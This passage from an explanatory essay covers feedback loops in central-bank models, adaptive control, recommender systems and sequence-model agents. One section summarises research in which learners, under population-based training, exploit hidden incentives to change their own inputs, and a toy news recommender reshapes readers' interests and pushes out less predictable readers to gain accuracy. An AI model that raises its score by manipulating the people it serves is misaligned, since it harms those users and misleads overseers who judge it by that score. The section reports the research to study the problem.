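Economists can try to measure the cost shocks and remove their effect, as Robert Gordon did with food, energy and import prices, among other things. His slope still weakened from −0.50 on data for 1962–96 to −0.31 when he extended the data to 2013. The curve may have flattened, or he may have missed some shocks. The financial crisis may have raised firms' costs while it cut output. Even a complete list of cost shocks would not be enough if the bank followed its rule exactly. In the table above, the gap is always the cost shock with its sign reversed, so a regression cannot separate their effects, just as recording the weather did not help the analyst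 of the heating.

Economists can use surprise changes in interest rates to estimate relationships that systematic policy hides. Christina Romer and David Romer estimated these surprises for the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, by removing the part of each decision that the Fed's own forecasts explained. Vansteenberghe reports that Barnichon and Mesters used these surprises to estimate a slope of −0.42 for 1969–2007, steeper than conventional methods gave. But surprises have become scarce as policy has become more systematic, and those in the Romers' series have typically been 2.5 times smaller since 1990. Economists also disagree about how to interpret surprises. Nakamura and Steinsson found that growth forecasts rise after an unexpected tightening, perhaps because people infer that the Fed has seen good news. Bauer and Swanson reply that the Fed and the forecasters may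 both be reacting to the same public news.

McLeay and Tenreyro's own estimates use regional data, because the Fed sets one interest rate for the whole country and can't offset a slump confined to Detroit. They collected inflation and unemployment figures for 28 metropolitan areas from 1990 to 2017. Pooling the figures gave a slope of −0.15. The slope steepened to −0.38 when they allowed each area its own average level of inflation and removed whatever all the areas had in common in a given year, including the Fed's response to national shocks. Their steepest estimate from national data for almost the same period was −0.20.

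That comparison is good evidence that policy masks part of the curve, but −0.38 is not necessarily the national slope. People in different cities may expect different inflation, and the available surveys covered only four broad regions. Estimating a national slope from a regional one also requires a model of how regions trade with and influence each other. Hazell and colleagues (2022) used such a model with data from American states and found a small slope that had declined only modestly since the 1980s.

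Other researchers think that much of the flattening is real. Del Negro and colleagues (2020) compared the effects of a change in demand before and after 1990 and concluded that the slope had fallen substantially. Bergholt and colleagues (2023) found a fairly stable slope and attributed more of the change to policy. Each result depends on assumptions about the economy that the other team did not make. Vansteenberghe's survey concludes that researchers have settled the sign of the slope and, when they compare similar estimates, its rough size in the era of inflation targets. He thinks no method has yet produced the national slope that a central bank needs, one that would stay the same if the bank changed its rule.

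### The curve after 2021

The inflation of 2021 to 2023 revived interest in the Phillips curve and started an argument about its shape. Benigno and Eggertsson proposed that the curve has a kink and becomes steep once vacancies outnumber unemployed workers. Crust, Lansing and Petrosky-Nadeau (2023), in *Reducing Inflation along a Nonlinear Phillips Curve*, used a similar curve to argue that American inflation could fall without much unemployment if employers cut vacancies instead of jobs. The curve fit well for a time, and the San Francisco Fed's *Staying on Course* reported that data after May 2023 still followed it.

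They no longer do. *When the curve moves, it's hard to stick the landing*, a page by the investment firm Marcellus, quotes a later note in which Petrosky-Nadeau adds data up to May 2026. Inflation excluding food and energy was 3.4 percent, although the 2023 curve implied about 2.5 percent for that state of the labour market. He thinks the whole curve has moved outwards, possibly because of tariffs and energy disruptions. In the notation above, u has risen and k may be unchanged.

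The kink itself may be an artefact. Beaudry, Hou and Portier (2025) found that it vanishes from American metropolitan data once they remove what all areas share in a given period. In national data it survives only if they measure expected inflation by professional forecasts rather than the expectations of households or firms. Faber and Züllig (2026) do find a steeper curve in tight labour markets across 18 euro-area countries, but they attribute most of the inflation surge to other causes. *The awakening of inflation and the return of the Phillips curve* (2026) likewise attributes euro-area inflation in 2021–22 largely to energy prices and supply problems, but gives demand and the labour market a larger role in the United States. Bernanke and Blanchard (2025), however, trace most of the American inflation to shocks that raised prices for given wages, and find no evidence of a kink in how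 wages respond.

Data on individual firms suggest why some economists call the curve flat and others steep. Gagliardone and colleagues (2025), using data on Belgian manufacturers, split the slope into two factors:

effect of output on inflation = effect of output on firms' costs × effect of costs on prices

Researchers have found that firms pass costs on strongly, but that output had only a weak effect on costs in the period they studied. The slope of the Phillips curve, which is the product of these two effects, is therefore small. *Anatomy (not Autopsy) of the Phillips Curve* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, presents similar work and describes the curve as "alive and steep" when economists measure activity by the cost of producing one more unit. Lenzu (2026), in *Does the Phillips Curve Steepen When Costs Surge?*, adds that prices can respond more than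 proportionally to very large shocks. A central bank that relied on the slope from a calm decade would then underestimate inflation in a turbulent one.

### The Lucas critique

In McLeay and Tenreyro's account, policy hides a relationship that stays the same. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that policy can also change the relationship. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The equations in an economic model summarise how people and firms make decisions.
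2. Those decisions depend on what people expect, including what they expect of the government and the central bank.
3. When the policy rule changes, people have reason to expect something different.
4. An equation fitted under the old rule will therefore give wrong predictions about the new one.

Suppose that inflation equals expected inflation plus 0.5 times the output gap. Inflation has averaged 2 percent for years, and everyone expects 2. The data from those years perfectly fit a steady trade-off in which each extra point of output comes with half a point more inflation. The central bank decides to hold the gap at 2 permanently and predicts that inflation will settle at 3 percent. In the first year it is right. Then people start to expect 3 percent, and the same gap brings 4 percent inflation, then 5, and so on.

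Each premise can have exceptions, so the size of the problem is an empirical question. People may follow rules of thumb that barely depend on policy, they may be slow to notice a new rule, or the change may be too small to bother about. Rudebusch (2005) found that the critique had modest practical importance for American monetary policy. Estrella and Fuhrer (2003) found that some models designed to meet the critique, with forward-looking households and firms, were less stable across policy changes than older models without them. However, Lindé (2001) showed that a standard test for the problem often fails to detect it in samples as short as those economists have.

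Thomas Sargent showed in 1976 that two models can fit the data equally well under one policy rule and give different predictions only after the rule changes. More data from under the same rule therefore cannot show which model is right. A model that kept predicting well after past rule changes has passed a useful test, but the next change may be of a different kind.

*Goodhart's law* is broader and less precise. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that any statistical relationship "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Suppose that one type of bank deposit has always grown in step with spending, and the central bank limits those deposits in order to restrain spending. Customers move their money into other accounts, spending continues, and the deposits no longer predict it. McLeay and Tenreyro suggest that their own result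 may be an example of the law. The three ideas nevertheless describe different things:

| Idea | What policy changes | What a central bank might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat problem | The correlation in the data, while the effect of the bank's action stays the same | Its action has no effect |
| Lucas critique | People's expectations, and through them the effect of the action | The action will have the same effect under a new rule |
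| Goodhart's law | The link between an indicator and the goal, for whatever reason | Controlling the indicator still controls the goal |

An experiment would solve the thermostat problem but not necessarily the Lucas problem. If the bank in the example above unexpectedly raised the gap for one quarter, it would correctly measure the slope of 0.5, but it would still be wrong about what happens when everyone expects the policy to continue.

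### A central bank that learns from its own data

Sargent's *The Conquest of American Inflation* (1999) combines the Lucas critique with retraining. In his model, the government uses a Phillips curve that leaves out expectations. It fits the curve to past data, chooses the inflation rate that looks best according to the curve, and then refits the curve to the resulting data.

In a simplified version, unemployment is 5 percent when inflation matches expectations, and each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by 1 point. The government tries to minimise the sum of the squares of unemployment and inflation. It controls inflation except for small random errors, and people correctly expect the rate it aims for.

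Suppose the government starts by aiming for zero inflation. The random errors surprise people, so the data fit the line unemployment = 5 − inflation, and the government takes this for a lasting trade-off. According to that line, the best choice is 2.5 percent inflation with 2.5 percent unemployment. But people come to expect 2.5 percent inflation, and unemployment stays at 5 percent. The refitted line is unemployment = 7.5 − inflation, and the best choice now appears to be 3.75 percent inflation. Each new choice is 2.5 plus half the previous one, which is Hardt's recursion with a feedback coefficient of 0.5. Inflation settles at 5 percent, and unemployment is still 5 percent.

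By then the fitted line is unemployment = 10 − inflation. The government believes that ending inflation would double unemployment, but it would not raise unemployment once people expected it. The belief fits everything the government observes, so this is a self-confirming equilibrium like the lender's.

However, Sargent's government gives more weight to recent data, which can free it from the trap. Suppose a run of chance events makes the fitted line half as steep, as unemployment = 7.5 − 0.5 · inflation. The best inflation rate according to this line drops from 5 to 3 percent. People soon expect the lower rate, so inflation falls without a lasting rise in unemployment. In the newest data, inflation therefore seems to have little effect on unemployment. The fitted line flattens further, and the government cuts inflation towards zero. Its model is still wrong, but its own policy change served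 as an experiment that led it to the right policy.

The escape is temporary. Once inflation is low and steady, the only variation left in the data comes from the random errors, which do move unemployment. As the memory of the disinflation fades, the apparent trade-off returns and inflation slowly rises again.

Sargent compares this account with a more flattering one, in which policymakers learned from Friedman, Edmund Phelps and Lucas that there is no lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment, and then acted on it. Both accounts explain why American inflation fell in the early 1980s. They differ on how likely it is to stay low, since a government that understands why inflation fell has no reason to let it rise again. The long period of low inflation before 2021 fits the flattering account more easily, though the model does not predict exactly how soon a relapse should occur.

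The slope of the fitted curve did change greatly. McLeay and Tenreyro estimate it at −0.94 for 1957–71, +0.21 for the rest of the 1970s and −2.27 for 1981–83, followed by two decades close to zero. A government that trusted such regressions would have drawn very different conclusions from one decade to the next. But McLeay and Tenreyro attribute the changes mostly to oil shocks, shifting expectations and changes in the Fed's conduct, all of which could have happened without anyone at the Fed trusting a regression.

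### Rival explanations of the same history

Several other accounts of the 1970s compete with Sargent's, and Vansteenberghe reviews the evidence for each. Clarida, Galí and Gertler (2000) blame the policy rule. They estimate that before 1979 the Fed raised interest rates by only 0.83 points for each one-point rise in expected inflation, so the real cost of borrowing fell as inflation rose. After 1979 it raised them by 2.15 points.

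Athanasios Orphanides reached a different conclusion using the figures the Fed had at the time instead of later revisions. On those figures, the Fed responded strongly to expected inflation in both periods. In his account, it stimulated too much in the 1970s because it wrongly believed the economy was running far below capacity, so it needed better measurements of output more than a better Phillips curve.

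Sims and Zha (2006) found that the model that best fitted their data kept the policy rule fixed and let only the size of the shocks change. The 1970s would then have been mainly a time of bad luck, or of drift in the sense used here. Primiceri (2005) allowed both to change and found that the Fed's response to inflation strengthened.

These accounts are hard to separate because the Fed's rule, like the curve, is hard to estimate from the data. Mavroeidis (2010) showed that the data after 1979 contain too little information to establish how strongly the Fed responded to inflation. One explanation he offers is that successful policy kept expected inflation too steady for anyone to measure the response, but he warns against inferring good policy from the lack of information. The best additional evidence is what policymakers wrote at the time. For example, the Fed's staff forecasts let Orphanides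 see what the Fed was reacting to, much as an intervention record would.

### Bursting in adaptive control

Engineers met this problem in *adaptive control*, where a controller keeps re-estimating how a machine behaves while running it. Good control keeps the machine close to its target, and a machine that hardly moves gives little information about how it would respond to a larger push. The estimates then drift, because most of what the controller records is measurement error and small disturbances.

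Take a chemical process in which any deviation in temperature would grow by half every minute if left alone. The controller estimates this growth factor, whose true value is 1.5, and applies a correction to cancel it:

next deviation = (1.5 − estimate) × current deviation

An accurate estimate removes the deviation at once. But deviations still shrink for any estimate between 0.5 and 2.5, so the estimate can drift far while the temperature looks steady. If it slips to 0.4, deviations grow by 10 percent a minute, and one of 0.01 degrees exceeds 1 degree after 50 minutes. The process itself has not changed, and an operator who watched only the temperature would have had no warning.

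The large deviation then provides the missing information about how fast the temperature moves. The controller's estimate returns to about 1.5, and the process settles until the estimate drifts again. Engineers call these outbreaks *bursting*. Brian Anderson analysed them in 1985 in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, where "persistency of excitation" means that the inputs keep varying enough to reveal how the system works.

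Sargent's government also goes through long calm periods that end abruptly without any change in the economy. In that case the sudden change is an improvement, and the trouble began because the government's equation left out expectations. Bursting can happen even when the controller has the right equation, because it has too little information to keep the numbers in it accurate. Engineers can stop the updating while the readings carry little information, or add a small test signal to the controller's commands, which is a form of deliberate randomization. The test signal keeps the estimates close to the truth but makes the temperature slightly less steady all the time.

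## Recommender systems trained on the behaviour they shaped

A recommender system, which picks items for each user from a large catalogue, has plenty of variation to learn from, unlike an adaptive controller, which runs short of information because it keeps its readings steady. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Netflix members watched almost 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026, and that about 80 percent of that viewing came from recommendations. But this means members chose most of what they watched from what the system showed them, so the records mix what people like with what they were shown.

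### Taste and exposure

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses Netflix data to estimate the two influences separately. On average, recommending a title triples the chance that a typical user watches it. The researchers checked their model with an experiment that randomly raised or lowered the share of recommendations from different categories.

Suppose 1 percent of ordinary members would watch a certain documentary without a recommendation, and 10 percent of documentary fans would. A recommendation triples both figures, to 3 and 30 percent. If the system recommends the film only to fans, then in the log 30 percent of the people who got the recommendation watched it, compared with 1 percent of everyone else. This thirtyfold gap combines a tenfold difference in taste with a threefold effect of the recommendation, and a model that ignores who got the recommendation will attribute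 all of it to taste.

The retrained policy therefore ranks items partly by their past exposure, and that ranking shapes the next round of clicks, as it did with the cooking and gardening clips.

How much a log reflects users' tastes depends on the recommender that produced it. A study of Netflix estimates that choosing the right audience for each title explained seven times as much of the difference in viewing as the mechanical effect of exposure. The two would have mattered almost equally under matrix factorisation, an older method that describes each user and item by a short list of numbers. The study also estimates that random recommendations would lower engagement by 16 percent.

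### Fixed tastes and converging behaviour

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) studied the effects of *algorithmic confounding*, which occurs when a platform models its users' behaviour without accounting for its recommendations. Users' tastes influence what they click now and, through their past clicks, what the system recommends.

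Their simulation had 100 users and ten new items per round, and they averaged the results over ten random worlds. Each item had a fixed utility for each user, meaning the benefit the user would get from it, and users knew nearly all of this in advance. In every round, each user picked the unused item with the highest value of

known utility × (position in the ranking)^(−0.8)

An item in tenth place therefore had to be 6.3 times as appealing as the top item for a user to choose it instead. The researchers compared a random ranking and an ideal ranking by true utility with four real methods: recommending popular items, matching items to a user's profile, following friends' choices, and matrix factorisation.

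The researchers ran two training schedules. In one, users saw only new items in random order for 50 rounds, then the researchers trained each system once and let it run for another 50. In the other, this start-up period lasted ten rounds, and they retrained the systems in each of the following 90.

To measure how alike users had become, the researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and calculated what share of the items chosen by either had been chosen by both. They compared this with the share under the ideal ranking. After a single training, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal ranking, then returned to that level. With repeated retraining, every system except the random one made users more alike than the ideal ranking did, and the excess kept growing without a corresponding gain in utility. Users whose choices had moved closest to their neighbours'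 also tended to get less utility. Chaney and colleagues suggest that a simple model may fit people with unusual tastes badly and steer them towards what others like.

Tastes never change in this simulation, so the convergence comes entirely from ranking and retraining. The two schedules are hard to compare, however, because they differed in more than how often the systems were trained. The systems that trained once had five times as much start-up data, and they could recommend only items that existed when they were trained. Since nobody chose the same item twice, users gradually used up the old items they liked best, which may be why the influence of these systems faded.

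Algorithmic confounding also distorts tests of new systems. Methods that resemble the recommender running when a platform collected its data have an advantage when tested on those data. For example, many researchers test on data from MovieLens. This film site recommends what similar users liked, so methods that work the same way will probably do well on its data. Chaney and colleagues advise platforms to at least record details of the recommender in use alongside users' behaviour.

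### When interests change too

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let exposure change what users want. They write μ for a user's interest in an item, with large positive values for enthusiasm and large negative values for dislike. Interest *degenerates* if it moves arbitrarily far from where it began. For an item that the system never stops showing, they prove two results:

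- Interest is *weakly degenerate* if there is some level above which each showing has a chance of raising it, and below which each showing has a chance of lowering it. (The proof also needs the size of the changes to vary smoothly with interest near zero change.) It will then pass any limit at some point, but it may come back.
- Interest is *strongly degenerate* if, in addition, no single step exceeds a fixed size, the average step is clearly upwards when interest is high enough, and it is clearly downwards when interest is low enough. It then goes to one extreme and stays there.

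In their simulation, a user with interest μ in an item clicks on it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). A click raises interest by a small amount δ, and ignoring the item lowers it by δ. At μ = 0 the chance of a click is 50 percent, so interest stays the same on average. At μ = 1 the chance is 73 percent and interest rises by 0.46δ on average, while at μ = −1 it falls by the same amount. Mild preferences therefore tend to become strong ones.

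Weak degeneracy is much less alarming than its name suggests. If a click lowers interest because the user has had enough of the subject, interest keeps returning towards neutral. It still counts as weakly degenerate, because a long enough run of chance events will carry it past any limit, though with small steps that could take longer than the age of the universe. About half the items in the simulation behave this way, since the researchers drew δ at random from between −0.01 and 0.01. The paper states that interest in every item tends to plus or minus infinity, but its theorem proves this only for items with positive δ.

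The researchers then compared five recommenders, each showing five of 100 items at a time for 5,000 steps. The user's interests moved fastest under a system that had information about which items clicks reinforced most strongly. A system with perfect information about the user's current interests came second, followed by two standard methods that learn from clicks while exploring. Random recommendations moved interests slowest. Greater accuracy made the problem worse. All the systems except the random one soon concentrated on five items.

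Adding a little noise to make the perfectly informed system explore sped up the change, because it led the system to items with stronger reinforcement. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the change. A steady supply of new items worked better for the systems that explored, since they then showed each item only a limited number of times. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe interests directly, so it is hard to find out whether real users meet their conditions. Their model also ignores any influence of one item or user on another.

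### Simulated shoppers and listeners

Newer simulations start from real purchase histories. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used records that Amazon customers had volunteered, which covered 2,191 people and 1,561 product categories after filtering. It simulated two years of shopping and retrained seven recommenders every month. Each simulated purchase had a fixed probability, called the *adoption rate*, of coming from a list of 20 recommendations. Otherwise the customer chose from a mixture of popular products, previous purchases and unfamiliar products.

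The researchers measured diversity with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over products and approaches 1 when almost all purchases go to one product. They compared results at the end of the two years across different adoption rates. As adoption rose from 0 to 100 percent, the average customer's coefficient fell by 11 to 35 percent, depending on the recommender, so individual purchases became more even. For most recommenders, however, total demand became more concentrated, and collective diversity fell by as much as 28 percent. Both can happen at once if each customer spreads purchases more evenly but over the same few products as other customers.

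The effects varied greatly between the seven recommenders. LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular categories and more than doubled the similarity between customers. NeuMF made customers up to a third less similar, and at full adoption it kept collective diversity about the same as without recommendations. NeuMF was also the most accurate of the seven.

The same group then reached an apparently opposite conclusion about individuals. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm with eight recommenders. At the end of the two years, individual consumption was again more even where adoption was higher, with a strong association for music and a weak one for shopping. But when they held adoption fixed and followed the same people from month to month, individual diversity declined throughout,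 with every recommender and on both datasets. They call the apparent gain in individual diversity illusory.

The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. The following Gini coefficients are invented:

| | After 1 month | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody follows recommendations | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Everybody follows recommendations | 0.20 | 0.40 |

In the last column, individual consumption is more even with recommendations than without them, as in the 2025 paper. In both rows, it becomes less even over time, as in the 2026 paper. The recommender's effect is the difference between the rows, which is the same after 24 months as after one.

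The decline over time is weak evidence that recommenders narrow people's choices, because Barlacchi and colleagues report that it followed a similar course at every adoption rate they tested, including zero, where nobody follows the recommender. Attributing the decline to the recommender would reverse the usual mistake of naive updating, in which analysts take a system's effects for a natural trend.

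Part of the decline may come from how the researchers measured diversity. The coefficient covers everything a user has bought so far. Suppose a shopper habitually buys coffee half the time and each of four other products, including tea, an eighth of the time. After buying coffee once and tea once, she has a coefficient of 0. After 80 purchases, 40 of coffee and ten of each other product, it is 0.3, although her habits haven't changed.

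The evidence that recommendations concentrate *collective* demand is stronger, at least for shopping, because there the result did depend on adoption. With a recommender called SpectralCF, the collective coefficient on the Amazon data rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. It rose most steeply with three recommenders whose initial recommendations covered only 2 to 7 percent of the catalogue, compared with 39 to 71 percent for the other five. On the Last.fm data, where SpectralCF covered 57 percent of the artists, concentration changed little. This fits the pattern of selective observation, in which an item the policy never shows has little chance to produce data in its favour.

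### How routine engineering loses the reason for a recommendation

A platform knows every input that led to a recommendation, so in principle it can avoid algorithmic confounding. In *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025), Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, all at the advertising company Criteo, show how ordinary engineering decisions remove this advantage.

In their main example, a team adds an input to its model and later removes it. The numbers here are invented. A shop recommends either a tent or a pair of boots. Half of its visitors are regular customers, who click on tents 12 percent of the time and on boots 10 percent. The other half are new and click on tents 1 percent of the time and on boots 5 percent. If everyone has to see the same product, boots are the better choice, with an average click rate of 7.5 percent against 6.5 percent for tents.

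Every night the team retrains the recommender on that day's log. From day 1 on, the shop also makes a few random recommendations for exploration. The table leaves out their small effect on the click rate.

| Day | Does the model use the type of visitor? | What the shop recommends | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No model yet | Either product at random | 7.0% |
| 1 | No | Boots to everyone | 7.5% |
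| 2 | Yes | Tents to regulars, boots to new visitors | 8.5% |
| 3 | No | Tents to everyone | 6.5% |
| 4 | No | Boots to everyone | 7.5% |

After day 2, the team stops using the type of visitor as an input because it is too much trouble, and goes back to the method that worked on day 0. But on day 2 the shop recommended tents to regulars, who click a lot anyway, and boots to new visitors, who rarely click. With both types of visitor pooled, the click rates in the log are about 12 percent for tents and 5 percent for boots. The retrained model therefore recommends tents to everyone and does worse than chance. Making one recommendation in ten at random on day 2 would not have prevented this, because the estimates would still have been about 11 and 5 percent.

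The error disappears on day 4 because the day 3 policy did not depend on visitor type, so the few random showings of boots revealed their true average. Merkov and colleagues found the same dip and recovery in a simulation with ten products and 400,000 samples.

The problem lasts longer if the team runs an A/B test, in which half the visitors get version A and half version B. Suppose A ignores the type of visitor, B uses it, and both train on a shared log. Tents look good in that log because B recommends them to regulars, so A recommends tents to everyone for as long as the test runs. The click rates are then 6.5 percent for A and 8.5 percent for B, a gap of 2 points. If each version had trained on its own log, A would have recommended boots and the gap would have been 1 point. Separate logs solve the problem but give each version less data.

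Dividing a system into modules can also introduce confounding. One team may build a model that predicts clicks and another a model that predicts whether a click leads to a sale, and the company multiplies the two predictions to choose an advertisement. If only the click model uses the type of visitor, the sales model is trained without that input on a log in which it influenced who saw which advertisement. Giving both models the same inputs would remove the confounding, but it may also make the sales model less reliable, because that model can learn only from people who clicked and so has fewer examples.

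Merkov and colleagues offer no measurements from live systems. They infer that most companies neglect the problem because nobody has published a method for avoiding it, and they describe this as reasonable speculation.

### Experiments on real platforms

The Netflix experiment that Aridor and colleagues analysed covered 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days, from February to April 2025. A control group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other group received every improvement Netflix released during the experiment. The improvements raised total viewing and the share that came from recommendations. They also moved viewing away from the most popular titles towards moderately popular ones, with little effect on the most obscure.

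The researchers, all of whom worked at Netflix, say this happens because recommenders tend to show blockbusters when they have too little data to tell whether someone would prefer a lesser-known film. Better methods need less data to recognise that preference. Moderately popular titles gain most because they have enough viewers for the system to learn from, while blockbusters already reach the people who want them.

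This result is compatible with the simulations in which recommenders concentrated demand. Those simulations compared following recommendations with ignoring them, while the Netflix experiment compared a good recommender with a slightly better one.

An earlier Spotify experiment by Holtz and colleagues (2020) compared personalised recommendations with a non-personalised alternative. Aridor and colleagues cite it as evidence that personalisation can increase engagement and spread total consumption over more products. Barlacchi and colleagues cite it as evidence that recommendations reduce the diversity of what people listen to. Both descriptions can be right if each listener kept to a narrower range but different listeners moved in different directions. That would be the reverse of the pattern in the Amazon simulations. For YouTube, Barlacchi and colleagues cite a 2020 audit by Ribeiro and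 colleagues, which found that exposure to extreme content increased along chains of recommendations. Such an audit doesn't show how much retraining contributed.

Such experiments are weak evidence about the long-run effects of retraining, even when they include millions of people. Sixty days is short, and both Netflix groups began with a recommender that had been learning from its own effects for years. The experiment also varied the algorithm's quality, not whether the system retrained. Randomly assigning people to groups doesn't separate the groups' data, either. If the older version kept learning from new viewing, most of that viewing would have come from members who used the newer one, as in an A/B test with a shared log. To isolate the loop, a platform would have to run separate systems for years and train each only on its own users' behaviour.

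*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It reports a large randomised field experiment on a temporary campaign to promote social good, run as part of a platform's content moderation. The campaign changed what users did, and the recommender learned from the changed behaviour and gave some categories more room in users' feeds. This unintentionally made the platform more engaging, and the effect on engagement persisted after the campaign ended.

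The researchers considered whether persuasion or novelty alone could explain the campaign's effect. The shifts between categories in the feed, the rates at which users responded to what they saw, and the differences between users all suggested that the recommender's adaptation also contributed. This is good evidence that a real system can turn a temporary effect into a lasting one, but it comes from a single campaign and doesn't establish whether such effects build up over many rounds of retraining.

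### Systems that gain by changing their users

A recommender can become more accurate by predicting its users better, or by changing who its users are and what they want. Suppose its click predictions are correct 90 percent of the time for half its users and 60 percent of the time for the other half, which averages to 75 percent. If the less predictable half leaves, accuracy rises to 90 percent even though the model has not improved.

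In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) define *auto-induced distributional shift* as a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. It is the opposite of drift, and it can be desirable, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicted. They are concerned about systems that come to exploit such changes without their designers intending it. They call an incentive to do so *hidden* if the training method gives the learner no way to discover it.

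In one of their tests, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. Zero is the best prediction for each number. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next turn. If both numbers have a variance of 1, always predicting zero for both gives an average loss of 2 per turn. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number, and still zero for the first, raises the average loss on the second number to about 1.25 but removes the loss on the first, so the total falls to about 1.25.

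Ordinary training doesn't find this trick, because each update reduces only the error on the current turn, which is smallest when the prediction is zero. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. A learner that happens to predict more than 0.5 has lower losses on later turns, so the procedure copies it. With large populations, learners often adopted the trick, although the loss function was unchanged. Changing the training method can therefore reveal a hidden incentive.

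The researchers also built a toy news recommender in which showing an article always increases the reader's interest in its subject, and readers use the service more often when the top article interests them more. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner and changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader remained. Learners with an accuracy below 60 percent caused less change with population-based training than without it, so only fairly accurate learners seem to have exploited the incentive.

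Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shift into this environment. They found that the choice of training method can increase the shift, but did not show that news sites change their readers in this way. As a remedy, they tried rotating learners among copies of the environment so that no learner would benefit from the changes it had caused. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed in the news recommender.

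None of the field experiments above tested whether a real recommender had become more accurate by making its users more predictable. The moderation campaign did lead a recommender to reinforce behaviour that had changed, but any system that treats recent clicks as users' preferences will do that, whether or not it benefits from the change.

### Whether retraining finds good items

Hardt's recursion implies that repeated retraining can recover an item's quality even when ranking influences clicks far more than quality does. Most of the simulations cannot test this claim, although their results seem to contradict it. In Barlacchi and colleagues' model, items have no quality. Customers who follow recommendations pick from the list with probability proportional to the system's scores. When customers choose for themselves, an item's appeal depends on chance and on its popularity, which earlier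 recommendations have already affected, so retraining has no stable signal to find.

Chaney and colleagues' simulation is a fairer test because its items have a fixed utility for each user. Repeated retraining in the simulation made users more alike without making them correspondingly better off. Its conditions still differ from Hardt's. Each user picks one item per round, so a small change in the ranking can switch the choice from one item to another, whereas Hardt assumes that outcomes respond smoothly. Simple models such as matrix factorisation also cannot represent every user's tastes exactly.

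An item's lifespan also matters because strong feedback slows convergence. A film can stay in a catalogue for years, which is long enough for estimates to converge if the platform retrains every night, but most news stories lose their audience within days. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, new items arrived every round and nobody chose the same item twice, so the systems had little chance to correct their first estimates.

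Hardt's result is therefore most plausible when items are long-lived, are all shown sometimes, and benefit about equally from a good position. SpectralCF would not meet the second condition, because it began by recommending 2 percent of Amazon's product categories. The Netflix experiment suggests that a mature recommender can move away from its most popular titles, but that change came from better algorithms, and the researchers did not test whether retraining the old algorithm for longer would have had the same effect.

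## Learning agents that read their own actions as evidence

A recommender's log becomes misleading when engineers retrain on it. An agent, a program that takes a series of actions and receives the result of each, can have the same problem within a single run, without retraining. Many agents use a *sequence model*, which predicts the next item in a sequence from all the previous ones. Engineers train the model on records of an expert at work, and the agent then takes the action the model predicts the expert would take next. Each action is added to the record the model uses to predict the next one, so the model processes its own choices as if the expert had made them.

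### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the error with two boxes. A prize is equally likely to be in either box, and the other contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The training records include which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

A model trained on these records learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. An agent then uses the model to choose for itself. It has no information about the prize, so it picks at random, say box 1. Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box the agent opens. If the model treats the pick as an observation of the expert, Bayes' rule gives

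P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

because the expert would have opened box 1 only if the prize was there. The model predicts a prize with certainty, and it would have been just as certain after picking box 2. If the model instead treats the pick as an intervention, the pick carries no information about θ:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = 0.5

The model then correctly predicts a 0.5 chance of a prize. Ortega and colleagues call the false certainty a *self-delusion*. Neither more demonstrations nor a larger model would remove it, because the model already predicts the expert perfectly.

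Here the agent finds out its mistake as soon as it opens the box. The damage lasts longer when results are noisy. Ortega and colleagues' second example is a slot machine with five arms, one of which pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert pulls the best arm 60 percent of the time and each other arm 10 percent. The agent starts with a probability of 20 percent that any given arm is the best. Suppose it pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as an observation, it weights each hypothesis by the chance that the expert would pull arm 3 and the chance of no payout:

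- Arm 3 is the best: 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03
- Any one of the other arms is the best: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015

The weights add up to 0.09, so the probability that arm 3 is the best rises from 20 to 33 percent after a failed pull. Treating the pull as an intervention removes the factors 0.6 and 0.1, and the probability falls from 20 to 8 percent. For the deluded agent, each pull multiplies the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by six, while each failure only divides them by three. Its belief that arm 3 is the best would therefore grow stronger even if every pull failed.

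Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method, with arm 1 as the best. The deluded agent found arm 1 in one run, but settled mostly on arm 3 in another and arm 2 in the third. In the arm 3 run, it pulled that arm nineteen times and won five payouts in total. The agent that treated its pulls as interventions ended up mostly on arm 1 in all three runs. Six short runs are weak evidence, but the way each method updates its beliefs explains the pattern.

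### When the error disappears

Self-delusion requires a hidden factor that influenced the expert's actions and also affects the outcome. If the agent can see where the prize is, its own pick adds no information, and both calculations give the same answer. If later observations quickly reveal the hidden factor, the error is small. The order of events also matters, because the pick would be genuine evidence if opening a box made a prize appear in it.

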